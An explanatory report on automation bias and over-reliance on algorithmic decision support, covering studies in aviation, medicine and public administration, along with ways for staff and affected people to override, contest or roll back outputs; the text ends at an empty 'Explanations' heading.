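# Preventing over-reliance on algorithmic decision support: how staff and affected people can override, contest and roll back its outputs

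## What does it mean to rely too much on a decision-support system?

Decision-support software produces a score, ranking, draft or recommendation that a person uses to make a decision. Hospitals use it to read scans, banks to rate borrowers, and public offices to sort applications. The usual reasoning is that the software handles the volume while a person catches its mistakes, but sometimes the person misses them. The organisation then needs to know why its staff missed the mistakes, and what anyone can still do about them once they have taken effect.

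For example, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support and sees a red "high risk" label next to the claimant's name. The software has compared the claim with wage records and calculated that the declared income is probably too low. The claim file contains payslips, a letter from the landlord and a note of a phone call, and the caseworker has a few minutes to decide. Rejecting the flag would release the payment but require her to type a reason. She accepts it, so the office withholds the payment and starts an investigation.

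Her click alone does not show whether she relied too much on the software. She did if, for example, the flag was wrong because the software had read a one-off payment of back wages as a monthly salary, and the payslip in the folder makes this plain. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. Researchers often drop the second condition. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on how people use such advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. That works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what each participant could see. In an office the second condition matters, because some errors are in a database that the caseworker cannot open. She could not find them however careful she was, so whoever runs the database has to fix them.

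Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. The caseworker might dismiss a correct flag because relying on the tool embarrassed her last week.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes decision-support systems as tools that help people analyse data and weigh options without deciding by themselves. But the EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because it came from the system, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. On this view, a decision is solely automated if no person plays a meaningful part in it, even if somebody clicks to confirm it. A caseworker who accepts every red label without opening a folder is therefore producing solely automated decisions, even if she is the decision-maker on paper.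 The law has its own test for when a human check is real.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It is a disposition, while over-reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. The caseworker may accept the flag because she assumes that software is better with figures than she is, which is automation bias. Or she may suspect that the flag is wrong but accept it anyway, because her manager counts closed files and rejecting the flag takes longer. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A staff survey about trust in the tool is therefore weak evidence of how staff use it.

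### Errors of commission and omission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research into automated aids, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. A person makes a commission error by following an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. A person makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the system did not detect it.

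The wrongly accepted red label is a commission error. The caseworker may never have opened the payslip, or she may have opened it, seen that the salary did not match, and concluded that the software must have information she lacked. These two cases look identical afterwards, but Skitka treats them as competing explanations of commission errors. The difference matters because more time and a better screen layout could help a caseworker who does not look at the payslip, but would do little for one who looks and defers to the software.

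The next claim in the queue leads to an omission error. The claimant has mistyped her rent, and the landlord's letter in the folder shows the correct, higher figure. The software should have labelled the mismatch but did not. The caseworker sees no red label and approves the claim, so the claimant receives too little each month. This fits the definition of over-reliance only if the missing label counts as an output. In practice it works as one, because staff read the absence of a label as an all-clear.

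Omission errors are also harder for an organisation to detect. Staff must decide what to do with a claim that has a red label, and the log records their decision, but an unlabelled claim may pass through with no record that anyone could or should have stopped it. An office that reviews only how its staff handled flagged claims will miss these errors.

### Complacency and anchoring

Writers on automation use two neighbouring terms, sometimes loosely.

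Complacency concerns how often a person checks. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article that develops a questionnaire on the subject, gives three elements on which definitions generally agree: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. Our caseworker might open every folder on Monday and, after a long run of correct flags, only one in ten by Thursday. She can do this without coming to believe that the software's judgement is better than her own. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, and proposes a single model for both. The two do overlap, because a person who rarely checks will make both kinds of error. But calling someone complacent presupposes a norm, so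 somebody has to state how much checking is enough. That norm can seldom be to check everything every time, because an office that rechecks everything by hand has little use for the tool.

Anchoring concerns amounts. It is the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure one sees, whether or not that figure is accurate or relevant. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the idea to work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, and describe a common way of measuring the pull of a recommendation, the weight of advice:

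weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person did not move towards the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative value means she moved away from it. If her first estimate already equals the advice, the value is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Suppose the caseworker reads the payslips first and puts the monthly income at £900. The software then proposes £1,500, and she settles on £1,200. She has moved £300 of the £600 between her estimate and the software's, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving about half the weight to advice is generally sensible when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, so this weight does not prove an error. But if £900 was correct, the software has led her to a figure that is a third too high. Because the log will show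 that she changed the output, she would still appear to be an independent-minded reviewer on a simple count of accepted and rejected outputs.

Rosbach and colleagues report that some researchers regard anchoring as a facet of automation bias. The two are worth distinguishing when an organisation designs its checks, because a rule such as "staff may change any figure" does not stop staff from adjusting the system's figure too little.

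### Why general distrust is no remedy

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Making staff more suspicious is not enough, because they can also rely on a system too little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite an older typology by Parasuraman and Riley that treats misuse of automation (over-reliance) and disuse (under-reliance) as opposite failures. People who have seen a system err may start to ignore its accurate recommendations too, a pattern that researchers call algorithm aversion.

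To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the tool raises 100 flags, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A reviewer is the member of staff who sees the output and may accept, change or reject it. Three rates describe her decisions. The agreement rate is the share of all outputs she accepts, the detection rate is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs she rejects.

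| Reviewer's habit | Agreement rate | Detection rate | False override rate | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Rejects half, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Rejects a quarter, at random | 75% | 25% | 25% | 65 |
| Reads the folder and usually judges well | 77% | 75% | 10% | 87 |

Rejecting every flag does worst here, worse even than accepting them all. The reviewer who rejects a quarter of the flags at random has nearly the same agreement rate as the one who reads the folder, so the agreement rate alone shows almost nothing about judgement. The number of correct decisions can also mislead. A reviewer who rejects flags at random and goes from rejecting half to rejecting a quarter gains 15 correct decisions merely because the tool is right more often than not, without getting any better at telling good flags from bad. For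 this reason, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits appropriate reliance into following the system when it is correct and overriding it when it errs, and looks at each separately.

The table also gives all errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally harmful. Withholding rent money from someone entitled to it may do far more damage than paying one inflated claim. An organisation has to decide which mistake it considers worse before it can define good reviewing.

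A final decision can also be correct regardless of how the reviewer handled the advice, because she and the software may have agreed from the start. Researchers therefore often ask people to record a judgement before they see the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for cases in which one party is right and the other wrong. If the person was right and the software wrong, she either keeps her view (correct self-reliance) or gives it up (over-reliance). If she was wrong and the software right, she either changes her mind (correct AI reliance) or keeps her view (incorrect self-reliance).

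Raees and Papangelis call this approach the "appropriateness view". They contrast it with a "traditional view", which compares only the output with the final decision, and a "dominance view", which considers whether the technology's influence on the person does good or harm. They find no consensus among researchers on which to use. For an ordinary office, the choice is partly practical. If the red label is already on the screen when someone opens the folder, there is no earlier judgement to compare, and only the traditional measures can be used.

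### Where someone can intervene

Even an excellent reviewer will miss some wrong outputs, including some she cannot detect. Other people therefore need ways to step in at other times. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the provider is the organisation that develops and supplies it. The system owner is the person within the deployer who is accountable for how the system runs.

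| What needs changing | Action | Who sets it in motion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single output, before it takes effect | Override or escalation | Reviewer | Reviewer, or a more senior or expert colleague after escalation |
| A decision already taken | Contest | Affected person | Staff with the power to change the decision; an outside body if the dispute continues |
| The system | Suspension, or return to an earlier version | Anyone who reports a fault, including reviewers | System owner; senior management when a whole service depends on the system |
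| The body of past decisions | Correction | System owner, auditor or outside body | Senior management, or a court or regulator that orders it |

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output in a single case. It is the quickest remedy but also the narrowest, because the caseworker who spots the misread back wages helps only this claimant, and the software makes the same mistake with the next one. The EDPS warns against assuming that a reviewer who has an override button also has the authority to use it, since staff may fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Escalation means passing a doubtful case or a suspected fault to someone with more authority or expertise. It can reveal a problem that affects more than one case. If three caseworkers report the same misreading, the system owner has grounds to suspect a fault in the software. Escalation can also be automatic.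 The EDPS recommends building in guardrails that halt the software and hand the case to a person when the case does not fit the software's criteria, for example when income records conflict with the declared income.

A contest is a request by an affected person to have a decision reviewed and changed. The claimant may know things that her folder doesn't contain, such as why her wages jumped in March. Her request can also alert the office to a fault that its staff have missed, so the EDPS wants organisations to use appeals and complaints to oversee the system. But a person can contest a decision only if she knows that something went wrong. The claimant with the mistyped rent, who receives a little less than she should and has never seen a red label, may not ask for a review.

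Suspension means taking a system, or one of its functions, out of use while someone examines a fault. The office could switch off the income flag and keep the rest of the software running. It then needs a fallback, which usually means doing the work by hand. If an update introduced the fault, the deployer can instead return to an earlier version, though it may need the provider's help. The system owner can make these choices quickly if management has given her that power in advance. If suspension would delay payments to thousands of households, senior management should probably decide.

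None of this corrects the decisions the system has already affected. "Rollback" can mean reinstalling an earlier version of the software or putting people back in the position they were in before its faulty decisions. An organisation can reinstall the software in an afternoon while the claimants it wrongly refused stay refused. Correcting past decisions means finding everyone the fault affected, including those who never complained, then reopening their cases and paying what the office owes them. Senior management has to commit the staff and money, but it may also have reasons to avoid looking. Outside bodies matter most here, because an external auditor can find the pattern and a regulator or court may be able to compel the organisation to act on it. They all depend on records of which version of the software scored each claim and what the caseworker saw when making the decision. Without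 those records, the office will struggle to work out whose decisions to reopen.

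## How often do trained staff accept wrong outputs, and why?

In published experiments, people followed an output that other evidence contradicted in anywhere from fewer than a tenth of cases to nearly all of them. Part of that spread probably comes from how hard the output was to check, and part comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

### Flight simulators

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an influential early experiment in 1999, and Skitka's NASA report appears to give the experiment's full figures. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended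 a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

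Despite this, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those who did not. An organisation that looks only at average performance would count this as a success. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, so the students' checking added almost nothing, even though students working without the aid caught 97% of the events it failed to announce.

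Professionals did no better in a related test. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

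### Clinicians

In a 2012 review of research on clinical decision support, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed a stricter measure that counts "negative consultations", in which a clinician judges a case correctly and then switches to the software's wrong answer. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the review found rates of 6% to 11% across medical disciplines.

Rosbach and colleagues applied the same measure to 28 pathology staff, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing needs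 at least that share of tumour cells.

In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the participant switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. The share of wrong outputs that misled someone must be higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. However, no group repeated the estimates without the AI. Pathologists disagree widely on this task, so some of the 38 reversals may have occurred only because people judge the same image inconsistently.

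The researchers measured anchoring separately by modelling each final figure as a weighted combination of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The participant's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Few answers crossed the 25% line, but overall the final figures moved almost halfway towards the AI's. Participants moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less strongly. As in the flight simulator, average performance improved. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

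*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

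Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the gap on the three flawed ones was probably larger. A test of automation bias would ideally also include a group with no advice, but this trial compared flawed advice only with good advice. Physicians who ignored the model and diagnosed every case alone might also have scored below those with correct recommendations. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the absence of help, which the trial cannot separate from the harm done by bad advice.

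The same caution applies to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
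|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A study of radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), has a better baseline because it compares people's accuracy before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. These drops are far smaller than the mammogram figures might suggest. The study's design may have reduced them, since people who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it.

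### Experiments that found little deference

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands and found none. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a predicted performance score from 1 to 10 and a personnel officer's short written assessment. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst assessment, so the two sources conflicted. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

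In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% of the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, against 11.9% of the consultant group. A second study with 904 people gave similar results. In the third, 1,345 civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

These large, careful experiments tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. That is a narrower question than in the flight simulator study, where Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Checking was also unusually easy because the contradictory assessment appeared in the same table as the score, whereas a caseworker may have to open a folder and read three payslips. Participants who followed the low score were not necessarily over-relying on it, since nobody knew whether it was wrong.

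The second study also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scored teacher a Moroccan surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had that name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The difference is only just significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = 0.042) and not significant on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). The Moroccan surname raised the share who dismissed her from 6.2% to 12.9% when the advice came from consultants, and from 10.6% to 11.6% when it came from the algorithm, but the difference between these two increases was not significant.

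The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud after an algorithm that used nationality as a factor flagged them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third study also used a different population, and its design cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of that change.

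These three studies therefore provide little evidence of selective adherence. They do cite experiments by Green and Chen that suggest it occurs, in which members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. If the pattern is real, an average agreement rate will hide it, because a reviewer can accept a normal share of outputs overall while doubting only those about one group of people.

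Other studies suggest that professionals use good advice too little. In 2025 Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct than on incorrect AI advice but relied little on the AI overall. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, contrasts this with its own finding that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The results may differ because the dermatologists judged images in their own specialty, while the nurses evaluated short written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that an earlier language model working alone outscored both the physicians who could consult it and those who could not. The physicians with access seem to have missed much of the available benefit.

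### Why people accept wrong outputs

Checking takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that how intensively people checked the output affected the quality of their decisions. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), human factors research shows the same pattern in medicine, where people who check less, for example by opening fewer drug references, follow more wrong advice. However, some participants in such experiments followed the software even after opening information that contradicted it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

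People also become less watchful when a tool is usually right. The prescribing study notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. This limits what an organisation gains from improving its software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and staff catch half of them, so 10 reach claimants. A better version makes only 10 errors, but staff have come to trust it and catch only one in five, so 8 reach claimants. The tool's error rate has halved, but the number of errors reaching claimants has fallen by only a fifth. The staff may be acting reasonably, since nearly all their checks find nothing.

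People can over-rely on a tool without believing it is almost perfect. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Workload has a less certain effect. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second limit on half of the images. Harmful switches, in which participants changed to a wrong answer, were equally common with and without the limit, at 19 in 280 each. With so few switches, the study could easily have missed a real difference in how often they occurred. The wrong answers participants switched to were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The weight participants gave the AI's estimate also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting earlier research,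 in which time pressure increased reliance on automation in one study and reduced it in another.

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid found the task just as hard as students without it and were no better at tracking the target, so the software apparently did not free up time for checking.

Staff may also accept wrong outputs because they see the tool as an authority. Skitka and her colleagues argued that people tend to conform to authority figures and may see computers as smarter than themselves. The pilots' reaction to the false fire warning fits this explanation, but it would also fit a habit of obeying alarms quickly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the idea more directly by showing two groups identical scores and changing only the stated source. Their results did not support the idea that people defer more to machines. There is some evidence for it elsewhere, as Rosbach and colleagues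 note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while a study of algorithmic advice by Logg and colleagues found about 45%. That comparison is weak because the tasks were different. Of the proposed causes, the special authority of machines seems to have the least support in these experiments.

People can also feel less responsible, and so do less, when they think that someone or something else is watching. After the flights, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Because the students were asked afterwards, some may have used the aid to explain behaviour that had other causes.

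In a second experiment in the same report, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also had multiplication problems to solve. The pairs made no fewer errors. This suggests that requiring a second signature may not reduce over-reliance in an office, particularly if the second person has their own queue of work.

Staff's own sense of responsibility may matter more than being told they are responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. The researchers tried to make some pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely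 both to feel accountable and to check.

### Loss of skill

Staff can also lose the skill they need to find errors, though this takes longer than the causes above, which can operate within an afternoon. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that automation leaves people to supervise it and step in when it fails, but takes over the routine work through which they acquire and maintain the skill to step in. A caseworker who has not calculated a claimant's income by hand for two years may look at the payslip and no longer notice what is wrong.

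Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect among doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed *without* AI before and after its introduction. *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (Hospital + Healthcare, 2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,400 procedures by experienced staff. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. It also reports that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection in an analysis that included patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69).

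The study was observational, and its authors stress the limits of that design, according to a media release on Scimex. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Once a clinic has AI, doctors may have reasons to examine some patients without it, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Workload or staffing may also have changed over the same months. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the result a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI partly explained it. A later editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring.

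The Polish study measured how well doctors work without the software, not how often they accept its mistakes. If doctors did lose skill at finding adenomas alone, they are presumably also worse at noticing ones the software has missed, but that is an inference. The figures are more relevant to what happens when an organisation switches a system off and expects its staff to take over.

### How far the results carry over to workplaces

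Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still rated fewer than half of those images correctly. In the pathology experiment, staff gave the AI's estimate less weight if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their own first estimates. But staff who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's stated confidence in her AI-assisted decisions is little evidence that she checks them well.

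Experiments like these may understate or overstate how often staff accept wrong outputs at work. Two differences could make them understate it. First, researchers include many wrong outputs so that they have enough to count. Wrong outputs made up 12 of 40 suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment, and three of six cases for the physicians with flawed advice. An office tool may err far less often, which gives staff more time to get used to accepting its outputs. Second, experiments usually last minutes or hours, while a caseworker may use the same tool for years.

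But participants in an experiment also lack some protections that staff have at work. They cannot phone the claimant or ask a colleague, and no patient suffers if they are wrong. In the mammogram study the AI product did not exist, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. They may respond differently to a tool whose behaviour they know. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in practice comes from the number of cases waiting, which a ten-second countdown may not reproduce.

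Data from patient care avoid some of these problems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent blood clots.

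## Which measures help staff catch a wrong output?

The easiest measure is to warn staff that the software can be wrong. Warnings helped in some experiments, but when researchers repeated one of these experiments with the same wording, the warning had almost no effect while the software was giving advice. Other measures have also had mixed results. Most take time, and some may lead staff to reject correct outputs along with wrong ones.

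### Warnings and general training

A warning is supposed to make people check more by lowering their expectations of the software. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the colour of most cells determined the diagnosis, so people could do the task well without help. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, which all had the same mix of colours.

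| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors on the ten pictures the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people recruited online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 15% to 19% |
| | No warning | 24% to 35% |
| 3 (243 people recruited online) | The same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
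| | No warning | 35% |
| | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

The ranges in experiment 2 cover two versions, one in which the AI raised false alarms and one in which it missed the disease.

In the first experiment, the difference between the group told the AI's error rate and the group told its accuracy was not statistically significant, so the data give little support to Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the error rate protects people better. The general warning in experiment 2 cut errors from about 30% to 17%. But in experiment 3 the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people who had the AI's help made about eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who worked alone. An office that relies on a warning therefore cannot know in advance whether it will reduce errors.

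A warning may fail because it gives only an average error rate. The students who read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they made the most errors. A caseworker can likewise know that one in five red labels is wrong without knowing which ones.

In all three experiments, participants were nearly always right when the AI was right, whether or not they had read a warning, so the warnings seem to have done no harm. But the task was so easy that people could have ignored the AI's correct advice and still scored well. On a harder task, a warning might make them reject good advice.

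*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of improving how people use advice from a language model. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved appropriate reliance, and only on one of the two tasks, which used questions from the admission test for American law schools.

Longer training has less direct evidence. The physicians in the Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had all taken a course on language models, but flawed advice still misled some of them. Those given flawed advice gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given good advice. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

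UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) explains why an office can expect even less from a disclaimer or an optional course. It draws on the introduction of Assist, an AI tool for government communicators. In one of its invented examples, a manager called Sarah uses AI to sift job applications. The tool gives each applicant a score and a short rationale. Her organisation offers optional training and requires hiring managers to check the scores before they shortlist anyone. Sarah reads every score and rationale, finds them plausible and changes nothing. She assumes that her organisation would not encourage her to use an unreliable tool, and she doesn't ask for a second assessor.

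Sarah has probably done everything the rule requires. But judging whether a rationale sounds plausible is different from judging the application, and nobody has made sure she knows what a biased score looks like. If every manager checks this way, any bias in the scores will affect the organisation's hiring decisions.

The toolkit calls disclaimers a "may contain nuts" approach and points out that few people read them. Someone with an allergy who reads a food label can avoid the food, but Sarah's job is to use the scores, and a general disclaimer doesn't identify the bad ones. The toolkit recommends continual training with concrete instructions for particular tasks and roles, which Sarah lacked. The Assist team made its own training mandatory. The toolkit's guidance is based on experience and imagined scenarios rather than a trial.

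### Practice on the system's actual failures

Training can show staff the mistakes their own tool makes. A caseworker who has worked through three claims where the software mistook back pay for monthly salary knows which line of the payslip to check. That should help her tell wrong flags from right ones better than just knowing that AI is fallible.

Most of the available evidence is about people simply seeing an AI fail early, which is cruder than failure-based training. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which such people became less inclined to follow the AI's advice. In their own experiments, they kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten pictures so that a bad first impression would not distort the results. They also warn that an early failure can cause algorithm aversion, so these studies are weak support for failure-based training.

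An office that uses exercises to train staff to catch wrong flags should include correct flags too. If the software is wrong in every exercise, staff will learn to reject flags. UK Government Communications recommends testing systematically what a tool does badly and telling teams which tasks need the most checking. Those tests could supply cases for the exercises. The office could then place known wrong outputs among real work (seeded errors) to check whether staff still apply what they learned. Somebody has to prepare the exercises, and a software update can make them obsolete.

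### Judging the case first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about a suggestion before they can accept it. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. In one form, the reviewer must record her own judgement before she sees the output.

A caseworker who enters her own estimate before seeing the software's output has something to compare it with. If she enters £900 as the monthly income and the software then proposes £1,500, she can see that one of the figures is wrong.

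In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs, in which people had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ones that simply added an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. In the radiography study described earlier, where people also answered first, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by a fairly small amount.

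*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. When a team's initial answer was right, wrong AI advice misled it only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed only 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to correct them. Both rates are very low, but we cannot tell from them how much having an initial answer helped.

The same study found a weakness in deciding first. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. People apparently treated the agreement as confirmation. A caseworker who misreads a payslip the same way the software does could likewise end up more certain of the wrong figure than if she had made no estimate.

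The larger drawback is that the reviewer does the whole task by hand before getting any help from the tool, which loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save. She may also type a placeholder to reach the next screen. An office could limit the requirement to decisions that do serious harm when wrong, such as withholding rent money, and to a random sample of the rest. It could also use the recorded judgements to measure how the output changes reviewers' minds.

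### Delays, prompts and withheld answers

Some ways of making reviewers think before they accept an output take less of their time. The system can delay the output for a few seconds, show it only on request, or prompt the reviewer to consider why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. This matters more at work than in an experiment, because staff who see the same prompt 40 times a day will find the quickest way past it.

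Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which none of three forcing interventions reduced the bias caused by AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Withholding the model's direct answer has somewhat better support than adding a disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested an intervention that presented the model's advice without directly stating its answer. People became better at relying on their own judgement on both tasks, whereas the disclaimer helped on only one, but they also needed significantly more time. In a benefits office, a comparable design might point out that two income records differ and leave the caseworker to work out which is right.

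Nicolas Spatola's research suggests that the form of assistance matters more as people keep using a system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than support for deliberation was. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. If he is right, a one-week pilot could favour the direct-answer version, since it saves time immediately and its harm appears only later. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

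In his earlier experiments, human experts influenced decisions more than algorithms did. This fits the Dutch school-board experiments, which also found no special deference to algorithms. But both kinds of advice changed how people evaluated their own decisions and whether they revised them. An output therefore gives a reviewer more information and also affects how she judges her own decision.

### Explanations

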